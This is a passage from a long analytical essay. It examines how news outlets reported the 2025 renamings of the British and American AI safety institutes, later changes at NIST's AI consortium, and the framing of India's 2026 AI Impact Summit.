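| McKeon | Its focus on bias and free speech | Crime and national security |
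| Infosecurity Magazine | Ethical issues such as bias | Countering AI cyber threats |
| Meyer | Societal risks and, apparently, loss of control | Some security risks, with a new team on crime |
| Computing | Bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" | Cybersecurity and crime |
| Transformer | Work on bias and ethics | Catastrophic and existential risks |

The view in the last row is nearly the opposite of Meyer's. Transformer acknowledged that some people had described the announcement as a move away from catastrophic risk, but thought the reverse was true. It said campaigners in 2023 had put governments under overwhelming pressure to include bias and ethics in "AI safety". In its view, dropping them left the institute with the dangers that could kill large numbers of people, under a name less likely to annoy Republicans. The newsletter expected other governments to follow. It called bias an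 important issue but "politically intractable in the near future".

This argument works only if the institute's work on extreme risks had suffered from sharing a name with the work on bias. Transformer said the pairing had made progress harder in American politics over the previous year, because Republicans would block a whole package over one part they disliked. It's less clear that a British body with steady funding and no need for votes in Congress had the same problem, unless the worry was about keeping the support of American companies and officials.

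### Reading the change as a message to Trump

Many reporters looked for the motive in Washington. Axios set the tone on the Thursday by reporting the new name alongside the Trump administration's move away from safety and JD Vance's remark about "hand-wringing". Kyle's statement to Axios called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", a line that is missing from the press release. Meyer wrote that Kyle had struck "a very similar note" to Vance and that the new mission appeared to be part of a strategy of falling into lockstep with Trump. Transformer, more rudely, told readers to see the rebranding primarily as an attempt to "suck up to Trump".

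So Meyer and Transformer agreed on the motive and disagreed on the effect. Many of the reports treated these as one question, but a government might drop the word "bias" to please an administration that dislikes it and still test models for weapons knowledge as rigorously as before, or more so. Even if the new name was meant to please Trump, the institute would not necessarily do less about extreme risks.

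The evidence that Trump influenced the change was mostly timing and tone, and the government's economic plans explain much of it without him. Martin Coulter, in *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand, partners with Anthropic*, for the start-up news site Sifted, wrote that since taking power in 2024 Labour had stepped away from calls to regulate AI and focused on how the technology could help public services. Fiona Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, gave both explanations. She wrote that Keir Starmer's January plan for AI had scarcely mentioned safety, and that stricter rules might have put off investors. She also reported that the government denied any link between American policy and its refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration.

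Some of what Kyle said that month fits poorly with the idea that he was in lockstep with Vance. According to Transformer, he told The Times the weekend before Munich that he meant to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory and was confident that Trump would not oppose it. But compulsory testing was only a promise, and Labour had made it before.

Some outlets treated the British decision as part of an international trend. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) grouped it with reports of coming job cuts at the American institute and the European Union's decision to abandon rules that would have made it easier for consumers to sue over AI harms. The article left open whether other governments were taking their cue from Trump, and the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Financial Times that she was cutting red tape to help European businesses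 compete, not giving in to Vance. Grouping the three made the British decision look more like a retreat from safety than the British evidence alone would. Cutting staff and withdrawing a law reduce what a government can do, whereas Britain had announced an extra team.

Britain and the United States had helped to set up an international network of AI safety institutes the previous November, and Singapore had signed its own agreement with Britain on research and testing the same month. Thian, writing for GovInsider, a site on public services in Asia, wondered what would happen to both if two of the network's leading members stopped talking about safety.

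### The company on the other half of the release

The government's new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, negotiated the agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbot. The agreement had little to do with the institute's remit, but the department announced it and the institute's new name in one release, and several outlets put both in one headline.

Under the modest agreement, the two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Meyer noted that it was the government's first such deal but not exclusive, and that nobody had mentioned money. The government also planned to use Anthropic's Economic Index when making policy on jobs and innovation. The index draws on anonymised conversations with Claude to work out how people use AI. The Stack quoted from the memorandum, which is not legally binding and leaves future government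 purchasing decisions open.

In the release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies and that Anthropic would continue working with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities. Computer Weekly printed both statements. McKeon, Meyer, Coulter and Infosecurity Magazine printed only the first, so they presented Anthropic as a possible supplier and not as a company whose products the institute examined. The Stack connected the two roles, joking that the government should be familiar with Anthropic because the institute had been testing its model a few months earlier.

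DSIT was now courting a company to help the economy while its own institute tested that company's models before release, with the company's permission. That doesn't prove that the testing would suffer, but such an agreement gives a department a reason unrelated to safety to want good relations with the company.

### What the critics objected to

The most widely quoted statement came from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI and data affect society. UKAuthority published the fullest version in Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, and it is more measured than the extracts elsewhere. Birtwistle accepted that dealing with national security risks was an essential duty of government and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". He objected that the department had explicitly removed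 bias from the institute's scope, and that nobody had said who would deal with the harms it no longer covered. He also thought the government still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

Reporters shortened Birtwistle's statement in ways that sharpened it. Birtwistle said that the government "appears to be" pivoting from safety to national security. The Independent, using the Press Association's second report, said "technology experts" were concerned that the government *is* pivoting, and left out the praise for the work on crime. The report also included a warning, missing from Say's version, that scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain showed how inaction could turn the public against the technology. Meyer's extract in Fortune quoted the finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases, but cut the sentence in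 which Birtwistle identified the source as the International AI Safety Report, so the best evidence in the statement reads like Birtwistle's opinion.

Full Fact, which had complained about the refusal in Paris earlier in the week, objected for a somewhat different reason. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations", but his argument was mainly about transparency and the data that companies use to train models. He said that if the government turned away from those questions, it would leave the decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. He told UKTN, a British technology news site, that security and transparency supported each other. The department had not mentioned training data in its release, and neither had Sunak when he described the institute's remit. Dudfield was using the name change to raise a wider worry about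 the direction of policy.

Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, did not mention bias. She took the security label at face value and asked whether the institute would do security well. Armed forces and intelligence agencies were starting to use commercial AI models, which have weaknesses that hackers can exploit and may leak sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted the evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. Her statement doesn't name Anthropic, but it applies rather directly to the other half of the release. News reports of the renaming mostly left out this criticism, possibly because it did not fit an argument about whether safety had lost out to security.

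The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) is one of the clearer statements of the view that the change reduced the scope of the work. The group, which campaigned in Washington, granted that a name change can be only a name change, but it saw a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in this one because security usually implies an enemy. Its argument would have applied to faulty systems as much as to biased ones. Two weeks later, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) also discussed scope, pointing out that instructions for building weapons can count as a safety issue under a broad definition, while bias drops out under a narrower one.

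Security vendors were more pleased. In *More Than a Name*, Dan Raywood's follow-up for the cybersecurity trade title SC UK, Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic called the new focus pragmatic. She said that people were already using AI "to spread misinformation, automate cyber-attacks, and manipulate public discourse", and that a security body was the logical answer. Two of her three examples are harms that Meyer had just told his readers the institute was abandoning. Button evidently assumed that a security institute would cover deliberate manipulation, and nothing in the release ruled it out. Joseph Carson of Delinea, another security company, was less enthusiastic and said that businesses still had to strengthen their own defences.

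### Had bias ever been a priority?

The official reply varied by outlet. A DSIT spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute, and this news makes that explicit". The spokesperson said the department was still committed to tackling bias by supporting regulators and the market. SC UK received a reply that began with the same words but ended with the claim that the institute was now "precisely where the British public expects it to be". Birtwistle had said that the change was out of step with what the public wanted and expected. Neither side offered evidence about public opinion in these statements.

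Kyle gave his own account on 24 February, in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. In the statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he put the claim in the present tense, saying the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The second half of that phrase changes the subject a little. Deciding what counts as discrimination is a political job, unlike the technical one of measuring whether a model treats groups of people differently, and a minister might well want to keep a testing body out of it.

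Kyle's letter to Onwurah (Kyle, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the idea that nothing had changed. He wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations" of such an organisation, which implies that it had been out of line before. He also explained that the work on bias now belonged with DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and its programme on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that systems work as they should.

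This partly answered Birtwistle's question about who would take over. But funding remedies for bias in particular products is different from testing the most powerful models before their release, and Kyle did not say that anyone would now check those models for bias.

Commitments in both documents weaken the view that the change was a retreat. Kyle had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers published them openly. He told Parliament that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise every model. He cited the International AI Safety Report to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious people. Birtwistle had used the same report to show that bias was a proven harm. Each chose the finding that suited his case, and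 Kyle's choice made loss of control part of the institute's work. The institute, UK AISI, later listed alignment and control among its research areas.

The spokesperson's "never" was the strongest of the official claims, and the record from 2023 and 2024 doesn't support it very well. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak's first example of a harm the institute would explore is bias. The AI Safety Institute later published its approach to evaluations, which referred to three key areas of risk: misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, told its members that testing before release focused on these areas and on safeguards. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* lists "the impacts on society" among the things that would most concern its staff, alongside cyber-attacks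 and chemical and biological misuse.

All these documents mention societal impacts, but only Sunak's speech mentions bias by name. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the institute's testing as covering models' ability to manipulate and their impacts on society, and doesn't single out bias either. A team could work on societal impacts by studying only manipulation, so the spokesperson may have been telling the truth about what the staff worked on.

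The best evidence on bias in particular is Meyer's report that the institute had invited grant applications on subjects including AI that manipulates public opinion and AI that reinforces social biases when transport or emergency services use it. The institute therefore gave these subjects some priority, which makes "never" an overstatement. But grants go to outsiders, so the invitation does not show that the institute's own scientists worked on these subjects. It also does not show how much work stopped in February 2025.

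Birtwistle worded his complaint so that it holds whether or not anyone had done much to tackle the risks. He described them as risks that the government had "previously committed to tackling" through the institute, and ministers had made that commitment and then withdrawn it. Headlines and opening paragraphs that said the institute was dropping its "focus" on bias made a stronger claim, since they implied that the institute had focused on bias.

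The institute had also changed the wording on its website. Politico compared the versions from before and after the announcement, and Transformer quoted its findings. The institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, and "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure" as a reason for testing. It had also removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare". Tech Brew reported that Politico had found these changes to match themes in Vance's speech.

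Until February 2025, the institute had publicly given unequal outcomes as one of its reasons for testing AI models. Rewriting a website takes little effort, though, and doesn't show which experiments the staff were running that week.

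## How the American press reported the loss of "safety"

For much of February 2025, American reporters led readers to expect worse for the US AI Safety Institute than a new name. It lost its director, missed the Paris summit and seemed about to lose most of its staff. It was still open when the Commerce Department renamed it on 3 June, so the announcement could be seen as either a reprieve or a retreat.

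### The closure that did not happen

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in the post. Insurance Journal published Dastin's Reuters story as *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). In the remarks he quoted, Kelly gave no reason for leaving and said she was confident that the institute's future was "bright". Dastin was more doubtful, noting that President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and that Trump's plans for the institute were unclear.

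Two days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had scrapped plans to send officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including the institute's staff, to the summit. Later summaries mentioned only the institute. On 20 February, Axios (2025) wrote that the institute's employees had "notably not been invited", which sounds like a snub aimed at them in particular.

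The threat of layoffs caused more alarm. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, and said this meant the institute "is gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more careful. It reported that the cuts could reach about 500 people, that officials had not made a final decision, and that the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

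The people at risk were probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a federal job. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was targeting them across the government, and most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Axios acknowledged on 20 February that nobody yet knew whether the administration disliked the institute's work or had picked the people who were easiest to fire. But its headline was about AI safety dying in government, and the article presented the layoffs, Vance's speech in Paris and the British renaming as one story.

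The bleakest account was Fortune's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025), which called the institute "effectively done for", though it later said more cautiously that the dismissals "may prove fatal". The Hill's *Potential cuts at AI Safety Institute stoke concerns in tech industry* referred to "long-held suspicions" that the institute would eventually close under Trump. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Hill that the administration's talk of American leadership was like a Trojan horse that hid the dismantling of federal responsibility for AI.

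The institute's defenders mostly cited national security and competition with China. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune that the cuts would be "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks. Even Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said first that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive, and only then turned to safety. They were probably choosing arguments that a Republican administration might listen to, and in doing so described something close to the body it announced in June.

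Axios (2025) reported on 4 March that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number first reported. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor programme, and none was technical staff. A few days earlier, Axios (2025) had reported that the institute's staff all had technical expertise and were still working on national security risks from the most advanced models, and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

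Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed the institute's escape to pushback from Congress, support in the tech industry and the staff's technical skills. It also reported that Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, had revealed on a podcast that Musk's company xAI had its own agreement with the institute. The two sides had signed it under Biden and never announced it.

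So, at least in that round, the institute escaped the job cuts that Tech Brew had counted as a sign of governments backing off AI safety.

### A word that some Republicans had wanted to change

Members of Congress had already been discussing a new name for the institute. Axios reported on 20 February that lawmakers from both parties had backed a bill in the previous Congress to rename it. Representative Jay Obernolte had said earlier that month that he would try again, with the name Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Republican Senator Todd Young had said in 2024 that he was prepared to change the name if that helped his Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill to establish the institute in law.

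Other Republicans objected to more than the name. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, had killed Young's bill, arguing that it would help the Biden administration over-regulate AI. His spokesman told Axios in February that the committee's Republicans thought the institute was built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" Young, by contrast, was among the senators who resisted the cuts to NIST.

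So a new name could mean opposite things in Washington. Young was willing to trade the old name for a permanent institute, while Cruz's office would presumably have wanted the work to change as well. The Trump administration took up a proposal that had support in both parties, although it chose its own name. Reporters who covered the June announcement without this history tended to present the renaming as the administration's idea.

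The administration had also started to change the work of the institute's partners. In early March, NIST sent a revised agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised on how to measure AI safety. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a WIRED story, reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also removed the development of tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic content. The new agreement instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

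Biometric Update, a trade site on identity technology, described the same agreement rather differently, writing that NIST had instructed the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. That would go further than deleting the phrases from a contract, though a scientist who wanted to stay on good terms with NIST might have reacted to both in the same way.

The March agreement is better evidence of a narrowing than anything in the June announcement, because it shows specific deletions from a document. It also came three months before the name changed.

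### The five days before the announcement

On 29 May, Axios reported that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, citing two sources. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which set out "largely the same responsibilities" as before, including work with other countries. Axios could not say what the new name meant for the mission. It suggested that readers would learn more from the resources the administration put into NIST, whose budget Trump had proposed to cut.

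Five days later the name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without "safety" or "leadership". None of the June reports explained the change, and most did not mention the earlier version.

Somebody in the administration may have removed "safety" at the last minute, or Axios' sources may have had an old draft. If the word was removed late, officials had largely settled the institute's duties while "safety" was still in its title. That would mean they decided on the name and the work separately, which would support the view that the change was a relabelling. But this inference relies on Axios' paraphrase of a draft that one source had seen, and the final version may have differed in more than the title.

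The word "standards" is easier to explain. At his confirmation hearing in January, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the one that had worked in cybersecurity. Meyer reported in February that Lutnick's idea was for the United States to set standards that the rest of the world would follow.

### What Lutnick kept, added and left out

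The US Department of Commerce's short announcement of 3 June, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), gave CAISI six duties and kept it inside NIST. The table compares each duty with what the institute had done, or promised to do, under Biden.

| Duty announced in June 2025 | Under the old institute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry with voluntary standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Kept, but for security only |
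| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and test for "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI; work on national security risks | Kept |
| Assess American and adversaries' AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Not in the announcement of 2023 | New |
| Look for backdoors, other weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI | Not in the announcement of 2023 | New |
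| Develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | A task force on national security | Kept |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and secure American dominance of international standards | Cooperation with other countries' AI safety bodies | New purpose |

Lutnick also described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. As Axios had reported in February, a Biden order had already given the institute that role for developers who wanted voluntary testing for "safety, security, and trustworthiness". Lutnick described the purpose of the testing as "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI. The arrangement with the companies is much the same, but his description keeps security and leaves out safety and trustworthiness.

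Most of the new material concerns other countries. The department wanted CAISI to check adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let the person who planted them misuse a system later, and for "other covert, malicious behavior." Researchers who worry about loss of control also look for covert behavior, and a test that finds it in a Chinese model would presumably work on an American one. But the department asked for this search only in foreign systems.

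The duty to oppose foreign regulation is the largest change. The old institute had some commercial aims abroad. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) recalled that it had talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies. But a scientific body that tests AI models would now also argue against other governments' rules for those models. If CAISI found an American model secure, a European regulator might reasonably wonder whether the finding was based on test results or meant to help the United States in negotiations.

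Some of the old institute's work, such as authenticating AI-generated content, has no counterpart in the list. Nextgov reported that in March 2024 Kelly had made watermarking, which lets people tell synthetic material from real, part of her vision for the institute. Lutnick did not mention it, and NIST had already cut it from the consortium's agreement. His statement also omits the "known impacts" of the 2023 announcement and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

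NIST was already using the word "innovation" to describe the institute's work before the name changed. In August 2024 it described the institute's task as developing tests and guidelines to "help accelerate safe AI innovation". The Trump administration put "innovation" in the new name but left out "safe".

The absence of bias and loss of control from the list proves little, since the 2023 announcement had not named them either. NIST may also still have been working on subjects outside CAISI's duties, since its Information Technology Laboratory had its own AI programmes, and CAISI was to work with them. The British government had been much more explicit about bias in February.

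### "Under the guise of national security"

Lutnick's words near the top of the statement are hard to reconcile with the duties listed below them. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence he said that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards", and the duties he then gave the centre are largely about national security.

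Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School who writes on technology policy, called the language "somewhat contradictory" in his newsletter the next day, because Lutnick seemed to want companies to meet national security standards without being limited by them.

Lutnick may have used "standards" in two senses, first for the rules he disliked and then, a few words later, for the ones he wanted. If so, the contradiction is mostly one of wording. On this reading, he accepts that some risks, such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and hostile foreign software, are matters of national security, but objects that officials under Biden used the phrase to justify rules and restrictions that had little to do with those risks. The word "guise" supports this reading, since it implies that real national security concerns exist.

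The problem with this interpretation is that Lutnick named no such rules, and the institute had no power to make any. The nearest candidate is Biden's executive order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office, so by June Lutnick had no requirements left in it to lift.

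"Censorship" is even vaguer. Republicans had accused the Biden administration of using AI policy to impose political views, and NIST's new interest in "ideological bias" came from the same complaint. Lutnick may have meant the earlier work on misinformation or fairness. If he did, this sentence was his only reference, and an indirect one, to the subjects that the British government had openly dropped.

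The sentence also seems to have mattered more to the politicians than to the people running the centre. On 10 June, NIST's acting director told the agency's outside advisers about the change. His slide, in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), describes CAISI as industry's point of contact for testing and research and does not mention censorship or foreign regulation. He may have left these out only for lack of space, since it was a single slide with a link to the full statement.

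Nextgov, Broadband Breakfast, FedScoop, MeriTalk and NBC News printed Lutnick's complaint about censorship. None of them asked which censorship or regulations he meant. A reader who saw only the quotation would probably have expected the government to stop testing AI for national security risks, which is close to the opposite of what he had ordered.

### The same six duties in different reports

Reporters covering the June announcement relied almost entirely on Lutnick's text, and the first American reports quoted no outsiders on the change. In February the press had quoted campaigners, academics and former officials, and reporters in Britain had soon found critics of Peter Kyle's announcement. The first American reports in June differed mainly in which parts of Lutnick's statement they used.

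*Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, published by FedScoop, a news site about federal government technology, made the best-known case for continuity. It said the new name signalled a move away from the term "safety", but found the body's primary role "more or less the same". It placed the decision among several policies that Trump had carried over from Biden, such as using federal land for data centres. It then listed the duties Lutnick had kept, which covered guidelines, voluntary agreements, testing and coordination. It did not mention the assessment of adversaries' AI, the search for backdoors or the campaign against foreign regulation, so its judgement is fair for the old duties but leaves out most of what was new.

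*US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, Robertson's report for the technology site The Verge, concentrated on what FedScoop had omitted. She wrote that the institute was moving from "overall safety" to fighting national security risks and preventing regulation abroad. She thought its duty on foreign influence probably covered DeepSeek, whose model had alarmed American officials that January.

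Robertson was also the only one of these reporters to compare the new list with specific work by the old institute, which had published draft guidelines on managing AI risks shortly before Biden left office. The guidelines covered biological weapons and other threats to national security, but also more common harms such as child sexual abuse images. Lutnick's list does not mention such images, although the British government had made the same crime a central concern of its new security institute four months earlier.

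Broadband Breakfast, which covers internet policy, described the change in a subheading as a pivot "toward national security and deregulation". "National security" fits the statement well, but "deregulation" does not, at least for the institute, which had no regulations to remove. The only rules Lutnick asked CAISI to act against were those of other governments.

NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* had a similar problem. NBC described the institute as one of the few federal departments devoted to oversight of AI, which overstated its power and made its renaming look like a greater loss. The headline was accurate about the name, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the institute's work was being cut. Further down, the reporter wrote that it was unclear whether the change would mean "any major changes to the institute's operations".

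MeriTalk, another government technology site, reproduced all six duties nearly word for word. It said that the new name "notably does not feature safety" and that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns. Lutnick had in fact promised that AI systems would remain secure, and MeriTalk restated this as a promise about safety. Nextgov similarly described CAISI as continuing with tests for "various safety measures" under a light-touch approach. Both sites' reporters still used "safety" in its broad 2023 sense, so they could report that safety work was continuing even as the department avoided the word.

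On 4 June MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, published the clearest statement of the view that the change was a relabelling. In *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, Whitford (2025) wrote that the move did not appear to alter the institute's work dramatically. She attributed the change to Republicans' "aversion to the word 'safety,'" which they equated with burdensome regulation. Her explanation fits the history in Congress, where Young had offered to give up the name to keep the institute, but it fits less well with the duty to oppose foreign regulation, which goes beyond branding.

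Whitford's explanation suggests why reporters could agree on the facts and still disagree about their importance. If Republicans associated the word "safety" with regulation, removing it might protect the testing from people like Cruz. Transformer had made a similar argument about the British institute. But a name chosen to reassure opponents of regulation may also make it harder for the institute's staff to make unwelcome requests of companies, and none of the June reports could have shown which effect was stronger.

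### Carvão's two verdicts

Within a month of the announcement, Carvão gave two rather different judgements of it. In his newsletter on 4 June he wrote that CAISI kept some of the institute's core objectives, and he found its emphasis on voluntary standards "reassuring". His main worry was whether CAISI would last, and he wanted Congress to authorise and fund it by law. He thought security dealt with technical and operational matters, while safety could also cover the social effects of AI, which he called "clearly out of fashion" with the administration. He ended by asking whether security would be enough.

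On 3 July, Carvão answered more firmly in Tech Policy Press, with two Harvard students as co-authors. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argued that the new name marked a change in the vision of AI governance. It said the old institute had rested on the premises that useful AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, while the new one put speed and competition first, a vision it called "accelerationism".

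Their main evidence included Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation, and a submission OpenAI sent to the White House in March, which suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies. The writers took this to mean putting speed ahead of scrutiny, and CAISI looked to them like the result. But Biden had already made the institute the primary point of contact for developers, so a front door already existed, though perhaps in a less convenient form.

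Finally, they had analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. Almost 94% of the comments from civil society focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, whereas 41% of those from the big technology companies supported accelerationism. They concluded that the administration had ignored the public. The figures are less lopsided than that conclusion implies, because most of the big companies' comments did not support accelerationism either. The comments were also about AI policy as a whole and came from people and groups who had chosen to write in, so they are weak evidence of what the public wanted from the institute.

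The argument is strongest on scope. Carvão and colleagues accepted that a security approach is well documented and measurable, but thought it could be narrow, because "safety" suggests a commitment to reducing harm in general and planning for long-term risks. Lutnick's list supports this concern, since he told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, a word that seems likely to discourage work on dangers nobody has yet been able to show.

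But they also associated the word "safety" with preventing catastrophes, and they did not mention that Lutnick had kept the tests for biological and chemical weapons. Attacks with such weapons are among the catastrophes that people in AI safety worry about most.

CAISI's official duties had not changed between the two articles. Carvão had moved from assessing the text of the announcement to asking what kind of government would write it. The second article reached a firmer verdict, but he and his co-authors still thought that CAISI could become a useful "first node" in a system of oversight.

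### May 2026: the consortium loses the word too

In early May 2026, almost a year after the renaming, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give CAISI early access to their models, and the press reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models. *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, quoted Lutnick's sentence about censorship as an example of the administration's earlier contempt for safety. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, described a move from "sneering dismissal" to "something that resembles a mild panic".

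That account describes the rhetoric fairly but the institute less accurately. Under the same statement that Lutnick's sentence came from, CAISI was also to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for cyber risks. xAI, which Platformer listed among the companies newly offering access, had signed its first agreement under Biden. A formal government review would be a change of policy, but the early access in May extended a practice the administration had never stopped.

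Later the same month NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name as well. The group, which Biden's officials had launched in 2024 with about 200 members, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Craig Burkhardt, now NIST's deputy director, said the agency wanted to expand its work on measuring AI to encourage innovation. The change carried out a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, which Trump's White House had published in 2025.

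FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called the new name part of a continuing shift in approach under Trump. Its reporter added that the consortium's activities had long been a mystery. Membership had grown to about 280, but NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That makes it very hard to judge how much safety work the consortium had done or what was lost, though it promised to continue some of that work.

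The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, led with the removal of the word "safety". It quoted NIST's explanation that the name reflected the group's "newly expanded goals", including innovation and AI adoption, and linked the decision to the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which promised to repeal Biden's order and its "radical left-wing ideas". The reporter noted that the consortium would have six task groups working on measurement and evaluation, but did not say what each would cover.

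FedScoop reported that the consortium's groups would cover testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, evaluation science and measurement, the bias and limitations of generative tools, documentation cards, and chemical and biological security. Its readers could see that the consortium still had groups on chemical and biological dangers and on the effects of AI, even though NIST had changed its name. Readers of The National could reasonably have concluded that the consortium had given up safety to promote AI.

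The group on bias is the surprising one on the list, given the revised agreement of March 2025. It may study whether AI tools treat people of different races or sexes unfairly, which is what most researchers mean by bias and what the deleted phrase "AI fairness" referred to. Or it may look for the "ideological bias" that NIST had asked members to reduce, meaning political slant in a model's answers. The title fits either subject, and so far the likeliest clue to which one NIST means is its choice of members. NIST planned to admit new organisations with relevant technical skills "on a first-come, first-served basis" and to ask existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

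## Delhi, February 2026: the "AI Impact Summit"

India co-chaired the Paris summit, where its prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that his country would host the next one. Neither of the two previous summits had "safety" in its title, and Delhi's "impact" replaced Paris's "action". But reporters often compared Delhi with Bletchley Park rather than with Paris, which made "impact" look like the direct replacement for "safety".

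### Why India chose "impact"

IndiaAI, the government programme that organised the event, explained the choice of "impact" in *About the Summit*. It listed earlier international efforts on AI and complained of a "fundamental gap" between what governments had promised and what had happened. Under the heading "A Time for Impact", it wrote that the summit would build on the three previous ones and move "from high-level political statements to demonstrable impact". Anne Bouverot had given a similar reason for choosing "action" for the French summit, so if IndiaAI was right, the gap remained after that summit.

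The organisers were mostly concerned with inequality between countries. They said a few states and companies hold most of the resources needed to build AI, which keeps everyone else from developing systems suited to their own languages and societies. Delhi was the first of the summits in the Global South, and India wanted the series to address what poorer countries needed from AI.

"Impact" can also mean harm. The British institute's 2023 plan had used "societal impacts" as its heading for bias, loss of privacy and manipulation. The Indian organisers used the word for both benefits and harms. They named lost jobs, worsening bias and rising energy use as urgent problems, and asked for results that would address "both AI's promise and its perils". But they ended by promising to "amplify the positive impact of AI".

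Safety remained in the programme as one of seven themes, which the organisers called chakras. The theme "Safe and Trusted AI" was meant to give all nations a part in overseeing AI and to develop technical safeguards. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, linked the summit's framework to India's "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build regulation into a system instead of leaving it to later compliance checks. This approach to safety suits systems already in use better than it suits the extreme risks discussed at Bletchley. The organisers' explanation does not mention loss of control.

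Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission, told the newsletter Transformer a week before the summit that the safety and security of the most advanced models would "remain on the table". None of the three main goals he gave in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* was about safety. The goals were to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as the world's supplier of AI services, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. The working group on safe and trusted AI, which Brazil and Japan chaired, was due to produce a shared collection of testing tools and a "global governance framework for AI". The leaders' declaration recognised the collection but did not mention the framework.

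### A further step, or a different subject

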